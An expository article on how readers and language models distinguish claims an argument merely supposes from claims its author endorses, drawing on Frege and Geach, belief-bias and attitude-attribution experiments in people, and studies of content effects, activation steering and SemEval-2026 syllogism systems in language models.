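# Do language models separate what an argument assumes from what its author endorses?

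## What it means to assume a claim without endorsing it

Authors often write down claims they do not believe. An economist may assume a rival's theory is true in order to test it, and a historian may describe what a minister believed without sharing the belief. To know what such an author thinks, a reader has to separate these claims from the ones the author asserts. People now often use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this kind of reading, asking them to summarize, quote and extend arguments.

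Two terms are needed from the start. An assumption is a claim that an argument reasons from, whether or not its author holds it to be true. Endorsement is an author's commitment, made in the text, to a claim being true. A short argument about wage subsidies (payments from a government to employers who take on workers) contains both:

> Suppose wage subsidies raise employment, as their defenders say. Then regions that ended the subsidies should have lost jobs. They did not, so the subsidies do not raise employment.

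| Claim | What the author does with it | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies raise employment | Supposes it, reports it as the defenders' view, and in the end rejects it | No |
| Defenders of the subsidies say that they raise employment | Asserts it in passing | Yes |
| Regions that ended the subsidies lost jobs | Derives it from the supposition, then denies it | No |
| If the subsidies raise employment, regions that ended them should have lost jobs | Asserts it, by means of "Suppose" and "Then" together | Yes |
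| Some regions ended the subsidies | Takes it for granted | Yes |
| Those regions did not lose jobs | Asserts it | Yes |
| Wage subsidies do not raise employment | Asserts it as the conclusion | Yes |

A faithful summary would be "The author argues that wage subsidies do not raise employment, since regions that ended them did not lose jobs, as they should have if the defenders were right." An unfaithful one would be "The author notes that wage subsidies raise employment and that regions which ended them should have lost jobs, though the losses did not appear." Nearly every word of the second summary comes from the original, but it reverses the author's position. This is an endorsement error: presenting an author as asserting a claim that the author only supposed, reported, conceded or rejected. The opposite mistake is a missed endorsement, as in "The author wonders whether wage subsidies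 might fail to raise employment," which presents the author's firm conclusion as a doubt.

### Content and force

The distinction goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. In his *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, he wrote every judgment with a sign made of two strokes. The horizontal stroke introduces a content, for instance that unlike magnetic poles attract one another. The small vertical stroke at its left end shows that the author judges this content to be true. Without the vertical stroke, the author takes no position on whether the content is true, but a reader can still draw inferences from it and use them to test it. *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (Geach and Black, 1952) collects Frege's main logical essays in English.

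Frege's later essay *Negation* argues for the separation by starting from questions. To ask whether the sun is bigger than the moon, one has to grasp a thought without yet judging it. If grasping were already judging, asking the question would amount to answering it. The statement that answers the question expresses the same thought, so grasping and judging must be separable in statements too. In Frege's classroom example, a teacher says "Suppose a were not equal to b" to a beginner who can see that they are equal and thinks this is nonsense. The beginner has confused a false thought with a senseless sentence. In his courtroom example, a jury may accept that if the accused was in Rome at the time of the murder, the accused did not commit it, without knowing where the accused was or who the murderer is. Frege counts three thoughts here (the "if" part, the "then" part and the whole) and one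 act of judgment.

In an 1897 fragment, reprinted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege distinguishes judging, which is inwardly recognizing that a thought is true, from asserting, which is communicating that recognition. Endorsement is public, like assertion, since a reader has only the text to go by, but it is somewhat wider. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) argues that speakers assert a claim only if they become committed to its truth by explicitly presenting it as true. The wage-subsidy argument's author never explicitly presents it as true that some regions ended the subsidies, but could not withdraw that claim without giving up the argument.

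Peter Geach argues in *Assertion* (1965) that a proposition can occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and remain the same proposition, which he calls "the Frege point." Inferences of the form "if p, then q; p; therefore q" depend on this. A speaker who makes this argument asserts p in the second premise but not in the first. If p changed its meaning between the two, the argument would be an equivocation and the conclusion would not follow, so assertion cannot be part of what p means.

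Almost no expression in ordinary language regularly marks a claim as asserted. Even "it is true that" does not, because one can write "if it is true that p". The word "if" also leaves the clause after it unchanged, so a listener who misses the "if" may hear a plain statement. For written work, Geach finds only a presumption that a nonfiction writer asserts any sentence that stands by itself between full stops and can be read as an assertion. This presumption is useful but unreliable. For example, "Then regions that ended them should have lost jobs" stands by itself between full stops, but its author does not believe that those regions lost any jobs.

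Not all philosophers accept that content comes without force. A 2021 symposium at the Collège de France discussed an alternative view, which Geach had mentioned and traced to Spinoza, that a thought has assertoric force unless it occurs as part of a more complicated thought. Geach was prepared to give up this theory sooner than the Frege point. The two views yield the same list of endorsed claims for the wage-subsidy argument, but they may differ over what happens when a reader loses track of the words surrounding a claim. If assertion is the default, the reader would then take the claim as asserted, and one would expect endorsement errors to outnumber missed endorsements.

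### The main frames

A frame is the wording or argumentative role that shows how an author puts a claim forward. Supposition is the most explicit frame and uses verbs such as "suppose", "assume" and "let". A conditional similarly lets an author assume a claim within a single sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", where the speaker may or may not believe that it is raining.

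An author can also deny a conditional without endorsing its if-clause. Elementary logic suggests otherwise, because on Frege's definition of the conditional, denying "if B, then A" means affirming B and denying A. *Natural Deduction for Assertibility and Deniability* (Punčochář and Grimau, 2022) shows that this definition fits English poorly. Someone who denies that "if I die today, I will be living tomorrow" has not said that they will die today. Likewise, an author who rejects the claim "if the region ends its subsidies, unemployment will double" has not said that the region will end them.

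In a refutation by contradiction, the author supposes a claim to show that it is false. The wage-subsidy argument is a loose everyday version, because its supposition contradicts an observed fact rather than itself. The supposed claim often comes first and gets the most space, so a summary that treats the most prominent claim as the author's view is likely to be wrong.

The verb used to report a view can show whether the writer endorses it. As Geach observes, someone who writes "A has pointed out that p" asserts both that A maintained p and that p is true, while someone who writes "A has maintained that p" asserts only the first. "A fancies that p" commits the writer to p being false. These extra assertions remain inside an "if" clause. Someone who writes "if ministers are under the illusion that subsidies raise employment, they will go on paying them" still asserts that the subsidies do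 not raise employment. Similarly, a writer who uses "the fact that p" in an "if" clause still asserts p. A summarizer who changes "maintained" to "pointed out" therefore adds an endorsement.

An author who writes "although subsidies raise employment, they cost too much" endorses the claim that subsidies raise employment. With "even if" in place of "although", the author grants the claim only for the sake of argument. Thought experiments need more care because the author may signal the assumption only once. After writing "imagine a country that pays half of every wage", an author can spend pages describing in the present tense what employers there do, without reporting on any real country.

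### Scope and discharge

Some frames, such as "if" or "according to the ministry", are in the same sentence as the claim. Others come several sentences or paragraphs earlier. Linguists call one form of this modal subordination, in which a later sentence depends on a possibility that an earlier one raised. Roberts (2015), in *Modal Subordination*, gives the example "A wolf might come in. It would eat you first!" The second sentence has no "if", but it still concerns only the case in which a wolf comes in. The word "would" is a clue to this. Another of Roberts's examples has a much weaker clue. "The birds will get hungry" is, by itself, a prediction about the winter. After "If Edna forgets to fill the birdfeeder, she will feel very bad", it applies only if Edna forgets, which the speaker does not particularly expect. Someone who quotes only the sentence about the birds gets the words right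 but makes a conditional prediction look unconditional.

A supposition's scope is the stretch of text over which it stays in force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), Stanisław Jaśkowski marked scope in 1934 by drawing a box around the part of a proof that depends on a supposition. The supposition is the first line in the box, its consequences go underneath, and a further supposition opens a smaller box inside. No line in a finished box can justify a line outside it.

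To leave the box, the author has to discharge the supposition, which means ending it and keeping only what follows without it. If the supposition A led to X, the author may write "if A, then X" outside the box. If A led to a contradiction, the author may write "not A". Frege had held instead that nothing can be inferred from a false thought and that the false thought must appear inside a true conditional. On both accounts, the author is committed to the conditional but not to A.

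The error of separating a step from the supposition it depends on is easiest to see in mathematics. Kocurek and Pavese, in *The Dynamics of Argumentative Discourse*, use the proof that there is no largest prime number. Suppose there is one, and call it p. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to p and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1, and by supposition there are no other primes, so the result must itself be prime. But it is larger than p, a contradiction, so there is no largest prime. The step that the product plus one is prime follows from the supposition, but it is false in general: for p = 5 the number is 121, which is 11 times 11. A summary that credited the mathematician with a formula for producing primes would attribute to them a false claim that they never endorsed.

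Prose has no boxes to mark where a supposition begins and ends, so its boundaries are harder to find. In an example from Kocurek and Pavese, the speaker first supposes that Paolo is from Turin and then says "Suppose instead he is from Madrid", where "instead" closes one supposition and opens the next. In another, the speaker supposes that Mark went to the grocery store, remarks in brackets that the store has all sorts of exotic fruit, and then concludes that Mark bought dragon fruit. The speaker asserts the remark about the store, even though it falls in the middle of the supposition. Similarly, "They did not" in the wage-subsidy argument comes before the supposition is discharged at "So", but it reports what happened in real regions. A reader who treated everything between "Suppose" and "So" as hypothetical would miss that the author endorses this report, which is the evidence for the whole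 argument.

### Validity, truth and endorsement

Three questions about an argument are easy to confuse. One is whether it is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The wage-subsidy argument is valid if "should have lost jobs" means "would have lost jobs". If it means only "would probably have lost jobs", the absence of job losses counts against the subsidies but doesn't settle the matter.

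Another question is whether the premises are true, and answering it takes employment figures and some economics. Regions that ended their subsidies may have had an export boom in the same year. In that case, the subsidies could have raised employment and the regions could still have kept their jobs. The conditional would then be false, but the argument would still be valid. Readers seldom have the figures and tend to judge by plausibility, which is how likely a claim seems given what they already know.

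Strictly speaking, a text shows only whether its author endorses the premises, not whether the author believes them, since authors can be insincere. Here the author endorses the conditional and the observation about the regions, and would still be endorsing them if both were false.

An argument's validity, its author's endorsement of its claims, and the plausibility of those claims can vary independently. Suppose another author writes: "If the subsidies raise employment, regions that ended them lost jobs. They did lose jobs. So the subsidies raise employment." This author endorses both premises, both may be true, and the conclusion may seem sensible to many readers, but the argument is invalid because the regions could have lost jobs for another reason. In the original argument, the step from the supposition to the job losses may be valid even though the author accepts neither the supposition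 nor the job losses. Readers confuse these questions when they judge validity or endorsement by plausibility, as when they approve an argument because its conclusion sounds right (psychologists call this belief bias in people) or assume an author endorses a supposition because it is common knowledge.

### When the text leaves endorsement open

Some passages leave unclear what their author endorses. Kocurek and Pavese give an example where the scope of a supposition is ambiguous. A speaker first supposes that it will rain and says the listener should carry an umbrella, then supposes that it will be dry and says carrying one would do no harm. The speaker concludes, "Therefore, you should take an umbrella." On the more natural reading, this conclusion discharges both suppositions and gives advice for any weather. It can also be read as still inside the second supposition, as advice for a dry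 day. This second reading would be clearer if the speaker added, "So either way, you should take an umbrella."

Similarly, it can be unclear where a report of someone else's view ends. In "Defenders say that subsidies raise employment. Firms hire people whom they could not otherwise afford," the second sentence may continue the defenders' case or give the author's own view, and a reader can't tell which from these two sentences alone.

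Tone can make it hard to tell what an author endorses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion gives "Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy" as a case of irony, where the speaker means the opposite, and "Is not Switzerland a peace-loving nation?" as a question with the force of an assertion. A reader who knows nothing about Switzerland could misread both. It can also be unclear what an author takes for granted. "John didn't manage to stop in time" normally implies that John tried, but the speaker can cancel this implication by adding "He didn't even try".

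Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Elizabeth Fricker has argued that an utterance is not an assertion if the hearer cannot fully determine its content or force, and John Hawthorne and others have objected. A summarizer does not need to settle this dispute. In the example about firms and hiring, "the author sets out the case that subsidies let firms hire more people" is accurate on either reading, but the two sentences don't give enough evidence for "the author believes" or "the author merely reports".

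## Belief bias and attitude attribution in people

People mix up these questions too, and psychologists have measured how much. In one set of experiments, people's opinions of a conclusion swayed their judgment of whether the argument for it was valid. In another, people read an essay knowing that its writer had been told which side to take, and still treated it as evidence of what the writer believed.

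### Judging validity by belief

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested belief bias with syllogisms, arguments in which two premises relate two categories to a third and the conclusion relates them to each other. The premises "No A are B" and "Some C are B" imply that some C are not A, because the Cs that are B cannot be A. They do not imply that some A are not C, because every A might be a C. The researchers picked categories that made one of these conclusions sound true and the other sound false. A separate group of people rated how believable the conclusions were on a scale from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7, giving "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" an average of 6.25 and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" an average of 2.81.

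This made it possible to combine a valid or invalid form with a believable or unbelievable conclusion:

| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 46% |
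| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 8% |

In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged one argument of each type, on four different topics. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words, written like news articles. The instructions told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. They were reasoning under a supposition, so whether cigarettes really are inexpensive should not have affected their answers.

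The effect of logic is the average acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the average for invalid ones, or (92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 19 percentage points. The effect of belief is the average for believable conclusions minus the average for unbelievable ones, or (92 + 92)/2 − (46 + 8)/2 = 65 points. Belief thus affected the students' answers more than three times as much as validity did, although they were asked to judge only validity. The interaction shows whether validity mattered more for some conclusions than for others. Validity made no difference for believable conclusions (92 − 92 = 0) and a difference of 38 points for unbelievable ones (46 − 8), so the interaction is 0 − 38 = −38 points.

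Later results were less extreme. In a second experiment, 64 students accepted 86, 62, 66 and 13 percent of the arguments, in the order of the table, which gives a logic effect of 34.5 points and a belief effect of 38.5. Some students saw only the premises, without an article, and others did not have to explain their answers, but every group showed the bias. For a third experiment, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to say twice that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. The 32 students still accepted 67 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 6 percent of those with unbelievable ones. Misunderstanding the task is therefore unlikely to explain the bias, unless people cannot follow such an instruction even when they try.

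### Why belief interferes

On one account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they disbelieve it. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It explains why validity matters more for unbelievable conclusions, but it fits the detailed results poorly. Evans and colleagues had some students think aloud. If disbelief prompts checking, students who started with the conclusion should have moved on to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so in 31 percent of all answers, compared with 27 percent when it was believable, a difference too small to explain the greater effect of validity on unbelievable conclusions. In the second experiment, students accepted 86 percent of the believable conclusions that were valid and only 66 percent of those that were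 invalid. If they had accepted every believable conclusion without checking it, validity would have made no difference.

Another account is that people misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives this example: all flowers have petals, and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them. Someone who does not distinguish possible conclusions from necessary ones may rely on what they know about roses. This helps explain why people accept so many invalid arguments with believable conclusions. It does less to explain why acceptance of valid arguments fell from 92 to 46 percent when the conclusion was unbelievable, because the conclusion of a valid argument must follow from its premises.

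According to mental-model theory, a third approach, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. If it is, and they find the conclusion believable, they stop. If they find it unbelievable, they look for another situation that refutes it. For example, a reader given the invalid argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes might picture some cheap cigarettes and some expensive, addictive drugs. The conclusion is true in this situation, so the reader stops and calls the argument valid. A longer search would have found a situation in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and the cheap cigarettes are not addictive. Both premises are true in that situation, but the conclusion is false.

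Selective scrutiny and mental-model theory both imply that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. Transitive-chain theory, in which unbelievable statements are harder to work with mentally, implies the opposite. Whichever theory is right, belief affects even people who attend to the argument. Among the Plymouth students who thought aloud and worked from the premises to the conclusion, 54 percent still accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable.

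### Worse reasoning, or more willingness to say "valid"?

In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged all of these theories. They argued that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to say "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. They based this on signal detection theory, in which each argument gives a person some impression of strength, and the person says "valid" if that impression is above a threshold.

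A made-up example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the perceived strength of valid and invalid arguments follows bell curves of the same width, with the average valid argument seeming one standard deviation stronger than the average invalid one. A person whose threshold is at the valid average accepts 50 percent of valid arguments and 16 percent of invalid ones, a gap of 34 points. If the threshold drops by two standard deviations, the person accepts 98 and 84 percent, a gap of 14 points. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives an interaction of −20 points, although the person's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments has not changed.

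Dube and colleagues tested this by asking people how confident they were in each answer. They used the ratings to trace how acceptance of valid and invalid arguments rises together as the threshold for accepting an argument falls. The results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on a single curve, as they should if belief affects only people's willingness to accept an argument.

The Plymouth figures fit this account less well. In the second experiment, students accepted 62 percent of valid and 13 percent of invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable, and 86 percent and 66 percent when they were believable. On the simplest version of the model, a threshold low enough to accept 66 percent of the invalid arguments should have led students to accept about 97 percent of the valid ones. This is only weak evidence against the threshold account, because pooling answers from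 people who differ in ability or caution can distort the calculation.

Other researchers looked for an effect on accuracy that a shift in the threshold for saying "valid" could not produce. Trippas, Handley and Verde report in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Another method is to show people two syllogisms and ask which is valid, so that a general willingness to say "valid" does not help them choose. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, belief bias disappeared when people could see both arguments together. When they could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately.

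In the largest reanalysis, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants and allowed for differences between people and between syllogisms. Overall, participants told valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not the conclusions were believable. But this varied between people. In one of the studies, 182 participants had also taken a three-question test designed to prompt quick wrong answers. For those who got at least one question right, the distance between valid and invalid arguments (set at 1 in the example above) was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For those who got none right, the distances were 0.49 and 0.55.

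Researchers also disagree about whether a believable conclusion lowers the threshold for accepting an argument or makes every argument that leads to it seem stronger. Standard signal detection data cannot distinguish these explanations, because adding a fixed amount to the apparent strength of every argument has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a model with two decision steps and favored the threshold explanation.

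Researchers agree that people accept more arguments when they believe the conclusions. But the same overall accuracy can come from poor reasoning or from a lenient threshold for accepting arguments. Studies of belief bias therefore have to report separate acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. This applies both to studies of people and to later studies that gave language models similar syllogisms.

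### Inferring a writer's attitude from an assigned essay

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked participants to work out what an author thought, which the syllogism experiments had not required. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba and said that a student elsewhere had written it for a political science exam. Depending on the booklet, the exam question required a defense of Castro's Cuba, required a criticism of it, or let the writer choose. Participants then estimated how far the writer would really agree with ten statements about Castro and Cuba, giving a score between 10 (most anti-Castro) and 70 (most pro-Castro). A second experiment, with 97 students, instead used the opening speech of a college debate, where people often argue for positions they do not hold.

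| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Free choice, pro-Castro | Free choice, anti-Castro | Assigned, pro-Castro | Assigned, anti-Castro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Second experiment | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |

The side taken in an assigned essay mainly reflects what the instructor asked for. If readers had ignored that side, their estimates of the two assigned writers' views would have been close together, near what they expected of an ordinary student. In the first experiment the estimates were 21 points apart, half the gap for writers who chose their side. Readers disagreed most about the writer who had to defend Castro. Some apparently took the essay as the writer's own view, while others discounted it almost entirely.

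Inattention does not explain the result, since readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech in the second experiment rated the debater's freedom of choice at only about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Writing an assigned speech of their own beforehand did not reliably change readers' estimates of the debater's attitude. Some debaters received instructions to attack Castro but gave a balanced speech, which would seem to be a strong sign of sympathy. Readers rated these debaters' attitude at about 40, no more favourable to Castro than that of debaters who had praised him on instruction.

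One possible reason is that a good speech shows familiarity with one side's arguments, and perhaps some sympathy with that side. But the effect remained in a third experiment, in which Jones and Harris played recorded speeches about racial segregation and listeners could hear the experimenter offer the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. On a scale from 15 to 105, where higher scores meant more opposition to segregation, listeners rated a northern speaker 59.7 after an assigned speech in favour of segregation and 89.5 after an assigned speech against it.

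Giving an assigned essay some weight as evidence of its writer's views may still be reasonable. The writers could have refused the assignment. They also chose how to make the case, and someone who half believes a position may find it easier to argue. Jones and Harris acknowledged this freedom and expected the effect to vanish if a speaker read out a prepared text under strong pressure. They concluded that readers gave the essays more weight than a rational analysis would suggest, but did not calculate how much weight would have been right.

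*The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* reports a version of the experiment about affirmative action. The side the writer argued shifted readers' estimates of the writer's attitude by 2.0 standard deviations when the writer had a choice and by 0.84 when the writer had none. Psychologists call the tendency to infer a writer's attitude even from an assigned position correspondence bias. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers have replicated it with this design for more than 30 years and for other attitudes, though mostly with American college students.

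### How the two mistakes differ

The Plymouth students confused whether a conclusion follows with whether they believed it. The Duke readers' mistake was closer to an endorsement error, because they confused what a text argues with what its writer believes. A reader of the wage-subsidy argument shows belief bias by calling it invalid because they are sure that subsidies work. If a debating coach had assigned the argument, a reader who concluded from it that the speaker opposes subsidies would repeat the Duke readers' mistake. A reader would make an endorsement error by reporting the opening supposition, that subsidies raise employment, as the speaker's view.

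The last two mistakes still differ in where the reader learns that the author may not believe the claim. Jones and Harris told readers this separately from the essay, which made its claims without qualification. A reader could accurately summarize it as "The essay defends Castro's Cuba", but would be guessing at a private attitude by concluding that "the student supports Castro". In "Suppose wage subsidies raise employment", the word "suppose" puts the warning in the text itself. The experiments do not show whether readers would be more likely to heed it there.

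Readers' own beliefs may also affect which views they attribute to a writer. Among readers of the assigned pro-Castro essays, those more favourable to Castro tended to think the writer was too. The correlation was 0.50 among only ten readers in the first experiment, and 0.93 among only seven in one group of the second. The pattern did not appear among readers who had first written an assigned speech themselves. If it is real, readers will be more likely to mistake a supposition for the author's view when they already agree with it. An experiment could test this by putting plausible and implausible claims after the same "Suppose".

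## Content effects in language models

Language models make a mistake much like the Plymouth students'. A content effect is any influence of subject matter on a judgment that should depend only on logical form. In models, it is the counterpart of human belief bias, and it probably comes from built-in knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training rather than from the text it is given.

### Early comparisons with people

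In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, on three kinds of logic problem. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers from published experiments.

The easiest task gave an assumption such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." and offered two endings, that seas are bigger than puddles or that they are smaller. The second ending follows from the assumption, although it is false. People and models both did well, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between believable and unbelievable answers. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to reading a supposition. The result suggests that even these older models could usually draw a one-step conclusion from a false assumption without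 substituting what is true.

Syllogisms were harder. People and all five models answered more accurately when logic and belief agreed, meaning that a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. This was mainly because they tended to accept any argument with a believable conclusion. In people, GPT-3.5 and two of the PaLM 2 models, validity affected answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it had for the Plymouth students. The researchers found no such difference in the other two models.

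The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver must pick the two cards that could disprove the rule. These are D and 7, since only a D without a 3 breaks it, but many people pick the 3. The same problem becomes easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. Realistic rules helped both people and models, although in two of the models the advantage was only marginally significant.

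Models resembled people on individual syllogisms as well as on average. Among syllogisms of the same type, models tended to get wrong the ones that people often got wrong. This does not show that the errors have the same cause, because models learn from text that people wrote and may have picked up some human errors from it.

### Measuring the effect

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten newer models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. A syllogism's two premises can combine in 64 ways, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion. The researchers filled in each combination with ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one. They counted a conclusion as plausible if it was true in the real world. This gave 1,280 syllogisms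 (64 × 10 × 2), of which they kept 30 percent for testing.

The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-32B judged each type when it had to answer "valid" or "invalid" straight away.

| Type | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100.00% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.92% |
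| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.50% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.04% |

To turn these four accuracies into one number, Bertolazzi and colleagues take the advantage that plausibility gives on valid arguments and the advantage that implausibility gives on invalid ones, and average the two:

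CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect is ½ [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = 0.348. A content effect of 1 would mean that the model's verdicts depended entirely on plausibility, and 0 would mean that plausibility made no difference on average. The formula is equivalent to the belief effect in the previous section, since accuracy on invalid arguments is the share that a reader rejects. On this scale the Plymouth students scored 0.65 and 0.385, though they judged different arguments.

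Like the belief effect, this number does not show whether plausibility makes a model worse at logic or only more likely to answer "valid". Qwen2.5-32B's figures fit the second explanation. It accepted 61 percent of the valid arguments and 2 percent of the invalid ones when conclusions were implausible, and 100 and 32.5 percent when they were plausible. Under the simple threshold model, lowering the threshold without changing ability would have given about 97 and 32.5 percent. Qwen3-14B fits less well. It accepted 61 and 3 percent when conclusions were implausible, and 97 and 9 percent when they were plausible, but a lower threshold alone would have given about 80 and 9. This model apparently also told valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions were plausible, whereas people, if anything, do better when they disbelieve the conclusion.

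Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, removes much of the effect. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 and raised its accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions from 61 to 93 percent. Across the ten models, content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with chain of thought. Only Qwen3-32B, which already had the lowest content effect, did not improve.

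Reasoning step by step does not always remove content effects, however. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to ignore plausibility and reasoned step by step, but still often reasoned to the verdict that plausibility favored.

### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

To find out why plausibility interferes, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Text passes through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B), and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

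At each layer, the researchers took the point for the last token before the model's answer. They averaged these points over all the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

v(validity) = average(called valid) − average(called invalid)

The resulting direction leads from "invalid" to "valid". They obtained a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true. In both cases they sorted the examples by the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct, because they wanted to know what its judgments depended on.

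Activation steering means adding a direction like this to the activations while the model works on a problem. The researchers added the validity direction at one layer when the model was going to answer "invalid", and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This changed almost no answers in early layers but nearly all of them in late layers. The plausibility direction was as effective at changing judgments of true and false.

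The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that are the same, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between validity and plausibility averaged roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked. As controls, the researchers extracted directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower categories. The similarity of these to the validity direction was much lower, between −0.17 and 0.13.

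Adding the plausibility direction also made models call invalid arguments valid, and adding the validity direction made them call false statements true. In nine of the ten models, steering this way at the best layer changed more than three quarters of the answers. In Qwen3-4B, it changed about half. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the activations, not the argument.

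But the two directions may instead overlap because "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and each direction contains a general tendency to approve. "Harmless" also expresses approval, which counts against this explanation, but calling a request harmless is not the same as calling it correct. If approval is what the directions share, steering with plausibility would show that models have a common signal for "this is right", but not necessarily that they confuse logic with facts.

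Models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. In a regression over 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.056 larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But chain of thought reduced the content effect without significantly reducing the similarity, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activations only immediately before the answer, and chain of thought may help earlier, while the model is writing out its reasoning.

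They also tried to remove the bias. They averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task, subtracted its average over the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62 to 82.21 percent, so the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, though they depended less on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. Reported accuracy rose from 86.54 to 96.70 percent, but the second figure may be a copying error, because it is also the one given for that model's chain of thought. The researchers chose the layer and the multiplier by comparing results, so the intervention may look somewhat better here than it would on new problems.

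Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments with false ones. If so, refutations by contradiction and thought experiments should be especially useful training material, since they use valid reasoning from premises that may be false.

### The SemEval-2026 competition

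SemEval, an annual series of competitions in automatic language analysis, devoted Task 11 in 2026 to content effects. In the simplest of its four subtasks, systems had to judge whether English syllogisms were valid. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow. Another subtask added irrelevant premises and required systems to separate them from the relevant ones. The remaining two repeated both exercises in 12 languages. Teams received 960 English syllogisms for training, and the test set for the simplest subtask had 191.

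Many of the best systems used a language model only to work out the form of an argument and left the logic to a conventional program. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash replace the categories with letters, for example "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then looked up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also used a table, and both teams got a perfect score on the simplest subtask.

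Other teams used theorem provers, programs that check whether a conclusion follows from formally stated premises. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B translated each sentence into formal logic and a prover judged the result. When the researchers asked the model to judge the formulas itself, it got 79 percent right, compared with 84 percent on the original English. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as labels, so formal notation alone did not remove the subject matter.

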